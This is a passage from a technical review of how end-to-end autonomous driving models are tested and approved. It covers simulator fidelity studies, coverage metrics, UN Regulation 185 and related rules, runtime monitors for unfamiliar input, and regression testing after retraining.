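A simulator can miss failures that would happen on the road or produce failures that wouldn't. Checking for either error requires running the same model through the same scenario in simulation and on the road. Yu and colleagues did not attempt this, partly because nobody can exactly repeat the traffic at a real intersection.

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by choosing a quiet residential street in Munich with parked cars. A small end-to-end model steered a Volkswagen Passat along 450 metres of the street at a fixed 20 km/h. They then rebuilt the street in CARLA and had the same model drive there, once with CARLA's own images and once with images from Gaussian splatting.

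| | Real street | Gaussian splatting | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of the route covered | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |
| Share of the driven path outside the corridor of the real drives | 0% | 67.3% | Not reported |

The two simulations used the same rebuilt road and parked cars, so the different results came from the images. An engineer who relied on CARLA's images would have rejected a model that could drive the street. The Gaussian splatting simulation correctly showed that the model could drive it, but for two thirds of its path the model was outside the corridor of the real drives, by about half a metre on average. That didn't change the result here, but it would in the tests with narrow gaps between parked cars, where a few centimetres decided the result. The comparison also covers only three runs per condition, with one small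 model and no moving traffic.

An easier check is to run a model on the real and the rendered images of the same recorded drive and compare its outputs. When NeuroNCAP did this, UniAD's path error averaged 1.16 metres over three seconds with real images and 1.24 with rendered ones. UniAD's detection score hardly changed (0.490 and 0.489), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413, so a renderer that is good enough for one model may be less suitable for another. *DecoupleGS* (2026) compared four renderers. UniAD's average error was 0.76 metres on real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 on rendered ones. The lowest time to collision fell from 3.5 seconds to between 2.4 and 3.3, so the choice of renderer alone can make a scene look more critical.

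This check works only along the recorded path, because there are no real images from anywhere else. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that three models made similar errors on real images and Gaussian-splatting images in open loop. When UniAD controlled the simulated car, its errors grew much larger further into the future. Without real images from the places it reached, it is hard to tell how much the rendering contributed to those errors.

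In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that try to measure or reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported measurements in more than one of these categories: sensor data or perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Convincing images alone don't establish that a simulator predicts crashes correctly.

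Engineers can also accept that a simulator is imperfect and use road tests to correct it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, rerun each road event in simulation, simulate many more events of the same kind, and combine the results:

Estimate = average road result − β × (average simulated result for the road events − average simulated result for the extra events)

If the road events were easier than usual in simulation, the formula adjusts the road average to compensate. The factor β depends on the correlation ρ between road and simulated results. As the number of extra simulations grows, the share of road tests still needed approaches 1 − ρ². Suppose an estimate would normally take 1,000 road tests, and engineers add 10,000 simulated events. By the paper's formula, they need 207 road tests if the correlation is 0.9, but 768 if it is 0.5.

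The method suits averages, such as the typical minimum time to collision in a cut-in. It is much less useful for rare crashes, since 207 road tests without a crash can't show whether simulated crashes correspond to real ones. Luo and colleagues say that rare outcomes and known failure types need separate tests.

### When the requested scenario doesn't occur

World models make coverage harder to measure, because the scenario an engineer requests may not be the one that occurs. A request for a pedestrian crossing at night in the rain may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. The model under test can also change the scenario, for example by slowing down so early that a planned close cut-in never becomes close. A team that measures coverage by counting requests would record the pedestrian crossing and the close cut-in as tested, even though neither occurred.

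WM-Cov, an auditing method published by Cui and colleagues in August 2026, measures coverage in three ways. Suppose engineers request 20 conditions, 16 of them occur, and 12 of those occur in at least one run that is neither an artefact nor a duplicate. Requested coverage is then 100%, realised coverage is 80% and valid coverage is 60%. Testing can stop when further runs add almost no valid coverage and almost no new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and artefacts are rare.

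The audit was tried on DriveArena, a simulator that combines simulated traffic with generated camera images. UniAD and VAD each drove in six described conditions, such as "rainy dusk", for 5 or 7.5 seconds. Of 360 requested runs, 304 were complete and 56 only partial. Run length mattered most, with 174 of 180 short runs complete compared with 130 of 180 long ones. A team that kept only complete runs would therefore under-represent scenarios that take longer to develop. In one group of 15 long runs, UniAD never returned a plan, and without an audit someone could have recorded these runs as having no failures.

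The study did not evaluate how realistic the images were, so a run could count as complete and still show too little rain. In a check of 141 simulated events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases, mostly because of disputes over duplicates. The check identified artefacts perfectly, so the number of distinct failures is less certain than the number of artefacts.

Interactive scenarios also make models harder to compare. Two models given the same request can end up in different situations, partly because they drive differently and partly because the generator made different images. Engineers need many runs per model to separate these causes.

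### A standard for the simulator itself

In November 2026, ISO published a specification for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy enough for safety evidence. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, ISO/PAS 34506:2026 is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It has three levels:

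- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its makers developed it
- the way engineers use it

A simulator could do well on the first level and badly on the third. For example, engineers might check its images and braking distances on dry roads and then use it to test driving in snow.

Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving models, contributed to the document. Its global policy lead for automated vehicles, Daniel Quirke, welcomed a single recognised standard but hoped to see it "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". Generative world models are an obvious candidate. They are trained networks themselves, so a qualification might not carry over to a retrained version. VAD lost detection performance on images that UniAD handled well, which suggests that engineers would also have to repeat part of the qualification for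 each driving model they test.

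## What part do scenarios play in approving end-to-end systems?

Authorities must decide which automated vehicles may go on sale, although nobody has settled how to qualify a generative simulator or find every missing scenario type. Under the main new rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, scenario tests are one of several kinds of evidence. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

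### Two treaties and a waiting period

The two texts have similar content but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing all or part of a global regulation into its own law, and must notify the forum in writing if it finds that it can't. China's representative told the forum's working party that China was preparing national rules that were based on the draft but more detailed.

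Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it takes effect on the day of adoption, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027. Members that object, or give notice that they don't intend to apply it from the day it takes effect, are not bound by it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected start date about a month after the June vote, which was too early for Regulation 185.

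The EU will probably add the regulation to its approval system soon. Manufacturers would then need approval under it to sell vehicles at Level 3 or above in the EU, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### A safety case instead of a fixed test

The new rules require a manufacturer to provide:

- a safety management system, which auditors examine and which covers the whole life of the ADS
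- results from virtual, track and road tests, with proof that the virtual tools are credible
- a safety case arguing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk
- monitoring and reports on how the vehicles perform once they are in use
- a device in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data

The ADS has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. For cut-ins, a manufacturer might claim in its safety case that the vehicle avoids every collision such a driver would avoid. It would argue that the cut-ins it tested represent those in the ODD. Its evidence might be a million simulated runs, some track tests that check the simulator, and recordings of cut-ins on the road.

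This differs from UN Regulation 157, whose reference driver lets an assessor calculate whether a particular collision was preventable. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation prescribes no single performance metric.

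Regulation 185 covers cars, buses and trucks in any ODD, so a fixed list of tests would be too long for some vehicles and irrelevant to others, and manufacturers could tune their systems to it. Without one, however, two competent assessors may reach different conclusions about the same safety case. The forum's working party has set up workshops where authorities and manufacturers can compare interpretations, and the first took place on 15 October 2026.

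### What the manufacturer must show about coverage

Foretellix, a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant provisions in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. They amount to a procedure with four steps:

1. **Identify scenarios.** The manufacturer describes how it finds and generates scenarios from data, expert knowledge and random variation. The scenarios have to include nominal situations (ordinary driving), critical ones (where the ADS must act promptly to avoid or soften a crash) and failures (such as a broken sensor).
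2. **Select tests.** Under paragraph 7.3.2.14, the manufacturer explains how its selection covers reasonably foreseeable conditions and explores the parameter space. Some tests must require the ADS to start a fallback response.
3. **Set targets.** The test plans state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", including coverage of the ODD's boundaries.
4. **Combine the results.** Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, assessors check whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case.

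Annex 7 defines coverage as the degree to which the scenarios include the driving situations needed to validate the requirements. It allows manufacturers to measure coverage using both the scenarios they test and the skills and performance figures the ADS demonstrates in those tests.

None of the provisions that Foretellix quotes contains a percentage. The manufacturer proposes a metric and a target, and the assessor judges whether they are reasonable. A legal minimum such as 95% would achieve little, because a manufacturer could reach it by describing scenarios more coarsely. Assessors therefore have to examine the scenario description as well as the percentage.

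Road tests are one of the three kinds of test that assessors must consider, so Foretellix goes too far when it also claims that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. But a mileage total alone would not satisfy these provisions, because it doesn't show which conditions the vehicle encountered.

The requirement to test nominal situations matters for end-to-end models because these tests can reveal failures that involve no other road user, such as braking for a shadow on an empty road. Testers still have to think of including the shadow. Measuring demonstrated skills also helps. If the list of skills includes "stops and waits at a blocked road", a model that always tries to squeeze through will never demonstrate that skill, however many cut-in tests it passes.

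Combined coverage can be complete without showing whether the simulator is accurate. Suppose a manufacturer divides its ODD into 100 conditions, simulates 90 and tests the other ten on a track. Combined coverage is 100%, but the manufacturer hasn't tested any condition both ways, so it can't compare the simulator with the real car. If it uses the ten track tests to repeat simulated conditions, coverage falls to 90%, but it gets ten comparisons. The separate requirement for credible virtual tools should lead manufacturers to repeat some tests. For an end-to-end model, they need to repeat enough to find out whether the model reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones.

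### Four lists and their combinations

A guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply both regulations in the same way. The working party submitted a version dated 13 November 2026 to the forum as an informal document. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore take effect about two months before the guidance is official.

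During the drafting, the European Commission proposed an explanation of combined coverage, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. In this proposal of 30 April 2026, assessors can evaluate coverage by four items and the dependencies between them:

- the operational environment
- the skills of the ADS
- the types of scenario
- compliance with the rules of the road

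A footnote acknowledges that no single item can robustly document coverage on its own.

The dependencies are the difficult part. Suppose a manufacturer lists 10 environments, 8 skills, 24 scenario types and 30 traffic rules. Thirty well-chosen tests could include every entry at least once, so each list would show 100% coverage, but the tests would cover only about 0.05% of the 57,600 possible combinations. Many combinations make no sense or don't matter, but deciding which ones matter requires knowing what affects the system. An end-to-end model might be affected by the colour of a truck, which is on none of the lists.

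According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Commission also proposed an explanation of how to select scenarios. It encourages manufacturers to give reasons for their choice of scenarios and for the total number. The revised text dropped references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for judging sample size. This gives manufacturers flexibility, but an assessor can conclude little from a total of 10,000 scenarios without knowing whether the manufacturer drew them at random from real traffic.

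### Tests that the assessor chooses

Assessors also run their own confirmatory tests. Under another Commission proposal, from GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the test scenarios depend on the ADS feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. Assessors may consult the system description and the manufacturer's safety claims when choosing scenarios. They may also test virtually, within the capabilities of the simulation tools.

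A few such tests can expose a false claim but can't establish a low failure rate. If an assessor draws 30 cut-ins at random and the vehicle passes them all, the assessor can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about one in ten. A system that fails in 5% of cut-ins would have a 21% chance of passing all 30. The assessor could run thousands in simulation, but if the simulator belongs to the manufacturer, any fault in it affects the assessor's results as well as the manufacturer's.

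The assessor's choice of tests matters more for a learned system than for a rule-based one, because the developer may have trained the model on close copies of the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor can account for this by keeping the speeds and gaps the same but changing the vehicles, buildings and light.

### How the EU's own rules compare

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 sets performance requirements and tests. Because these systems are complex, it also requires manufacturers to document that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, has written an interpretation of the regulation with an appendix on generating scenarios and measuring coverage. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation on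 3 March 2026.

Under both the EU and UN rules, then, prescribed tests aren't enough to show that a system is safe, and the manufacturer has to supply the rest of the argument. The EU regulation, as published in 2022, also suggested 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an acceptance criterion manufacturers could use. By the rule of three, confirming this on the road takes 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. A manufacturer that adopts this criterion has a clearer target, but still has to rely mostly on indirect evidence, including scenario tests, to show that its system meets it.

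### Do end-to-end models need rules of their own?

Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, describes the UN rules as "technology neutral" in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Neutrality is useful because a pedestrian is equally at risk from a modular stack and an end-to-end model, and rules written around one architecture would soon be out of date.

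Japan nevertheless proposed in October 2026 that end-to-end systems be considered separately. The proposal credits them with responding flexibly to traffic and costing less, since they depend less on detailed maps. But it also raises three concerns, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs: people can see little of how the model decides, its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

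Poor reproducibility weakens scenario tests. Even a model that always gives the same output for the same images can behave differently between runs on a track, because slight changes in the light and the car's position alter the images it receives. If a model fails one time in five at a given cut-in, it has an 80% chance of passing a single run and a 51% chance of passing three in a row. Assessors who run each scenario once will therefore miss many such failures.

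An unknown root cause makes it hard to decide which tests a repair should pass. If a car hits a truck because its tracker lost the truck in low sun, engineers can test the new tracker on other vehicles in low sun. With an end-to-end model, they may not know whether the sun, the truck or the road layout caused the crash. They would have to vary all three when testing the retrained model, and could still miss the cause if it was something else.

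Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need specific requirements, and only then amend the regulations. Until then, manufacturers of these systems must meet the general coverage provisions, and engineers have little research to guide them. In the May 2026 study by Song, Nouri and colleagues, 21 practitioners at Volvo Cars rated the completeness of testing for such systems as one of the top two open questions, and the researchers found only one paper on it. Other companies may have unpublished methods, but Regulation 185 will require every applicant to define and justify a coverage target.

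### Leaving the rest to monitoring

Because testing can't prove that no scenario was missed, both the UN and EU rules leave some uncertainty to be dealt with after deployment. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring organisation FIA similarly treats the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

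In the earlier example, a car meets ice falling from a truck once per 10 million kilometres, and 30% of these encounters cause a serious crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day covers 73 million kilometres a year, so it would meet falling ice about seven times in its first year and have about two serious crashes. Monitoring would probably reveal the problem, but people might be hurt first.

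Manufacturers can learn sooner if they also study the five or so encounters that don't end in a crash. The European Commission has tested "leading indicators", which measure near misses and risky behaviour, on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the US study of everyday driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Each score is the probability that the indicator ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

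Those are good results for human drivers, but neither indicator would give much warning if an ADS hit something it hadn't detected, such as a sheet of ice in the air.

What one manufacturer learns may help others. In September 2026, the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging information relevant to scenarios. If manufacturers shared this information, a single incident of a truck shedding ice could lead all of them to test for it.

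### Tesla's system and the driver as backup

Tesla has taken a different legal route in Europe with its supervised driving system, an end-to-end product. Regulation 185 doesn't apply to driver assistance, so the system comes under UN Regulation 171, with exemptions for functions that the regulation doesn't allow. Tesla dealt with the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW. EU law permits exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer presents test results showing at least equivalent safety. A national authority can grant provisional approval for its own country, but EU-wide approval requires a Commission decision on which the member states vote.

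Regulation 171 treats the driver very differently than Regulation 185 does. According to its text on EUR-Lex, driver assistance never replaces the driver, who remains responsible for the vehicle, and only an ADS can by definition manage every situation reasonably expected in its ODD. The driver is supposed to handle whatever a driver assistance system can't, as with cruise control, so the manufacturer doesn't need to argue that its scenarios cover everything the car may meet.

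The same assumption limits what supervised driving can prove about the model. Suppose a system would crash once per 100,000 kilometres on its own, and the driver prevents 99 of every 100 of those crashes. The cars then crash once per 10 million kilometres. If drivers become less attentive and prevent only 95 of every 100, the cars crash once per 2 million kilometres, although the software hasn't changed. These rates measure the driver and the system together, so a low rate could come from a model that would crash a hundred times as often by itself.

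Supervised driving still produces useful recordings, especially of moments when the driver takes over. To use them in an application under Regulation 185, a manufacturer would have to estimate how each takeover would have ended without the driver. Recordings can't show this, so the manufacturer would need a closed-loop simulation.

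## Can the coverage argument be adapted to end-to-end models?

Under Regulation 185, each manufacturer decides how to argue that good results on a set of scenarios show a vehicle is acceptably safe across its whole ODD. Regulators, safety engineers and developers disagree about how much an end-to-end model weakens that argument and what could repair it.

### Judging only how the vehicle drives

*Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022), by DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, contains an argument for leaving the method unchanged. DGITM values scenarios because they test performance "regardless of the design or technologies used". The other approach it discusses divides a safety target for the whole system among the system's functions, so it depends on the design. An end-to-end model has few separate functions, which makes testing the driving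 itself look even more useful. DGITM calls its scenarios an "external and ex-post benchmark", meaning that an outsider can apply them to the finished system.

DGITM generates rare situations by combining road layouts, manoeuvres, traffic hazards, malfunctions and poor visibility, instead of waiting for them to appear in recordings. But it says its method can't demonstrate a quantified level of safety. The method also mostly leaves out malfunctions of the driving system itself, because these depend on the system's design.

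Some failures of learned systems come from neither a hazard nor a malfunction. When the planner PlanT 2.0 swerved for roadworks in the opposite lane, no component had broken and no other road user had done anything dangerous. Combining hazards with malfunctions wouldn't have led anyone to test for this failure.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Philip Koopman (2018), a longtime specialist in self-driving safety, argues that the remaining risk may lie mostly in rare events that nobody has listed. His example compares two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles:

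| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each type occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types met in a billion test miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Result of repairing every type met | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

A distribution with so many rare types has a "heavy tail". In that world, a billion miles of testing and repair achieve almost nothing.

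Companies could sort the surprises in their private logs by type to tell whether there are few types or many, which a total count can't show. In a log of 1,000 surprises drawn from 100 types, nearly every type would appear several times. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their type, and the Good-Turing estimate would give a 99% chance that the next surprise is of a new type.

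In 2018, Koopman wrote "Heavy Tail Distribution" with a question mark after it. He is more confident in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that companies have realised "there are too many edge cases to catch them all". He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, including new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person may have a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if the person is a road worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round.

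On this definition, any mistake that isn't due to an equipment defect is an edge case. The claim that edge cases dominate the risk is then almost automatically true, and the definition covers situations that every catalogue contains. The end-to-end models that crashed into oncoming cars in NeuroNCAP had seen few such encounters in training, yet a scenario test exposed the problem easily. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes also shows that a robotaxi can do better than human drivers on ordinary crashes despite unlisted events. That rate is weaker evidence about deaths, and Koopman credits part of the industry's performance to remote assistants, people a car can contact for help.

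Koopman also doubts that new training data will reliably fix a known problem. He cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, but calls this speculation.

### More data and learned simulators

Developers of end-to-end models don't claim that data alone will make them safe. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that learns end to end but still supports a "robust behavioral safety case".

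Wayve's main tool for this is a learned simulator. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a world model that generates multi-camera video of common and rare situations. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and can turn a recorded drive into a dangerous one or change how a scene looks. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, relays the company's claims that simulated results closely match those on the road and that testers now reject a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. James doesn't give the rejection rate before or after the drop, which matters because a fall from 50% to 10% would leave many more bad tests than a fall from 5% to 1%.

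NVIDIA trained its driving model Alpamayo 2 Super on roughly 115,000 hours of video, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 3.5 million miles, which would contain three or four surprises in either of Koopman's worlds. NVIDIA may have selected unusual drives, so there could be many more. NVIDIA also trains models in closed-loop simulation. According to its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, this exposes compounding errors and edge-case failures that fixed recordings miss.

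The disagreement is about how well end-to-end models generalise. If a model trained on enough varied traffic can also handle situations absent from its training data, a heavy tail of strange situations need not produce a heavy tail of crashes. The small research models in *Fail2Drive* generalised poorly, but nobody has published a comparable test of a commercial system.

### Describing more of each scene

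The most direct repair is to add appearance and context to the catalogue. Cui and colleagues describe each simulated run by its ODD conditions, the interaction between road users, the level of risk, the ego vehicle's behaviour, the kind of failure and whether the run is valid evidence. They then combine two kinds of coverage:

Coverage = α × (weighted average for single categories) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

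The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Engineers should also report the parts separately, because an average can hide a category with no coverage.

Pairwise testing can cover many extra details with few tests. Thirty yes-or-no details, such as "brake lights on" or "wet road", have about a billion combinations, but eight well-chosen tests include every combination of any two. However, Koopman's road worker example combines at least three details (a stop sign, a person and a pole that isn't fixed in the ground), so pairwise tests could miss it.

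A richer description helps only with cues that researchers already suspect. PlanT 2.0's reliance on cones came to light only through experiments.

### Measuring coverage inside the network

Engineers could avoid guessing which details matter by measuring how much of the network the tests activate. For ordinary software, they measure what share of the code the tests execute. This is nearly useless for a neural network, because every image runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring "neuron coverage" instead, the share of neurons (the network's basic units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. It reported that a handful of inputs could reach 100% code coverage while activating less than 34% of the neurons.

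The measure makes intuitive sense, but later studies found that it and its successors predict failures poorly:

- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 sets of 1,000 images on a newer measure. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer images altered to fool the network (a correlation of −0.54).
- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined a measure based on how much the tests differ from the training data. On two image classifiers, it correlated positively with faults in only three of 30 configurations.
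- *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that generating tests to raise coverage works less well than using the network's gradients, which show how small changes to an image affect its output.

One likely reason is that activating a neuron doesn't show whether the network used it correctly. A neuron that responds to pedestrians counts as covered once it activates for one pedestrian in daylight, even if the network misses most pedestrians at night.

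Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found further problems with a leading measure called Neural Coverage, which rises as neurons' outputs vary more. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls even though the team has run more tests. The measure's inventors proposed counting a test only if it raises the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered it by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so engineers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

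Some evidence is more favourable. Kim and colleagues cite a method called Input Domain Coverage that correlates strongly with finding faults. It uses a separate network to describe the test images, so it doesn't examine the tested network's internals.

Much of this research concerns small image classifiers, and a better measure for driving models may exist. But a manufacturer can't assume that internal coverage is evidence of safety. It would first have to show that test sets with higher coverage reveal more of its own model's failures than test sets of the same size with lower coverage.

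### Tests the model hasn't seen

To prevent developers from training a model on the exact test, an assessor could keep the speeds, vehicles and backgrounds secret and publish only the scenario types and parameter ranges, so that manufacturers know what is expected. DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023) similarly recommends drawing parameters at random, so that manufacturers can't optimise a system for known tests. DGITM considers random selection more credible but also more burdensome.

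If the assessor reveals which secret tests a vehicle failed, the manufacturer can train on them, so the next attempt needs new tests. Even with new tests, a manufacturer can raise its chance of passing by trying repeatedly. A vehicle that fails 1% of cut-ins has a 5% chance of passing all 300 in a random sample. If the manufacturer submits ten retrained versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The assessor therefore has to count attempts as well as passes.

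Randomising the details around each test addresses a different weakness, the assumption that one run represents every scene with the same parameters. Repeating each test with ten different appearances requires ten times as many runs. But a team that only wants the overall failure rate can give each existing run a different random appearance, without adding runs. Suppose a model fails whenever the car cutting in is a certain kind of white van, and such vans make up 2% of traffic. Ten thousand simulated cut-ins by a red hatchback would never trigger this failure. If the vehicles were drawn at random from real traffic, the model would fail in about 200 of those runs, though engineers would need further runs to work out that the van was the cause.

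People still have to decide what to vary and how often each variant occurs. Song and colleagues found only one relevant paper on complete testing of end-to-end systems. Its method selects recordings by driving skill, such as changing lanes, and learns how their parameters vary together to generate plausible new versions. The practitioners liked this method but said they still lacked a way to set a coverage target. They were sceptical of another method that alters individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such images.

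Learned simulators make it easier to vary appearance, but they also need validation. Wayve is working on that validation with the University of Warwick in DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

If testers can't list every situation, the vehicle could at least detect when it is in an unfamiliar one, as Koopman called for in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). A common method records a network's internal features during training, fits a probability distribution to them, and raises an alarm when new features are improbable.

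In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested latent-space monitors on LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. The best monitor flagged 15.9% of frames as unfamiliar. The average error was 0.66 metres in the flagged frames and 0.50 metres across all frames, but removing the flagged frames only lowered the overall average to 0.47 metres. The network did worse in unfamiliar scenes, but many of its errors occurred in scenes that looked familiar to it.

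A monitor can instead learn from examples of failure. For the end-to-end model VAD, Advani and colleagues defined a failure as a planned path that differs from the human driver's by more than two metres on average. They scored each monitor by the probability that it ranks a random failure above a random success:

| Information the monitor receives | Score |
|---|---|
| VAD's internal planning features (512 numbers) | 0.868 |
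| The car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path (24 numbers) | 0.924 |

Adding the internal features to the 24 numbers brought no statistically clear improvement. The same was true when failure was defined by distance to other road users or contact with the road's edge. Assessors could therefore build a good monitor without access to the model's internals. But the test used recordings, so it doesn't show that either monitor would prevent a crash. Some of the 0.924 may also reflect speed, since a faster car's path can diverge further in the same time.

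False alarms are the main drawback. If a monitor checks the scene every second and wrongly raises an alarm 0.1% of the time, each car will call for help unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. At two minutes per call, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need about 120 remote assistants for false alarms alone. Koopman also estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the situation. That could be fast enough at a closed lane with early warning signs, but not in a cut-in that leads to a collision after 1.35 seconds.

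For fast events, the check has to be automatic. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the Alpamayo model with "independent safety checks". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which a model trained end to end also outputs objects and road features that other software can use to check its driving. Such a check could have caught many of the NeuroNCAP crashes in which the model had detected the other car and planned a path into it. The check can't catch a collision with something missing from the model's object list.

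These checks could also preserve part of the coverage argument. A rule that stops the car from driving into a detected object depends on positions and speeds, which scenario parameters describe well. Engineers could test that rule thoroughly with an ordinary scenario catalogue, then make the more limited claim that the vehicle won't hit objects it has detected in time to stop.

### What survives retraining

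Koopman (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update "potentially invalidates previous experience". Retraining leaves the scenario catalogue intact and exposure roughly the same, but every failure probability was estimated for the old version. An update meant to improve driving near school buses can change how the model responds to cut-ins, because both behaviours depend on the same weights.

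Developers can keep some earlier test results valid after an update by freezing part of the network. If they retrain only the planning head, earlier tests of what the perception part detects still apply, but the update can't improve perception.

After updating an end-to-end model, developers may have to run the tests again and compare the two versions scenario by scenario. Suppose each version fails 50 of the same 100,000 tests. The update looks harmless because the total is unchanged, but if only ten of the failures are the same, it has fixed 40 and introduced 40 new ones.

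Rerunning old tests can't reveal new failures in situations they don't cover. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues used their search method, CoCoMagic, to compare the original InterFuser with a version they had retrained on additional data (*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, 2025).

1. They took 11 rules about how driving should change when the scene changes. For example, the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. Such rules avoid having to define the correct path for every scene.
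2. The software evolved two groups together, one of starting scenes and one of changes to them, such as adding a pedestrian or rain.
3. It ran each combination on both versions and favoured those in which one version broke the rule much more than the other.
4. It repeated promising runs twice and used the median result, to avoid mistaking simulator noise for a difference.

Each search could evaluate up to 500 scenarios and took 7.4 hours on average. The difference in rule-breaking averaged 1.55 on the researchers' scale, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for a standard evolutionary search. When they put a pedestrian on a crossing in one scene and changed the weather to rain, the original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

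The update also improved some behaviour, for example in certain scenes with obstacles directly ahead. CoCoMagic summarises such patterns as readable rules, which helps engineers decide what to test next. As with other searches, the number of differences it finds is not a failure rate. Some of the 11 rules are also debatable. For example, one requires the car to slow down whenever day changes to night, which may be unnecessary on a well-lit, empty street.

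### Stating a weaker claim

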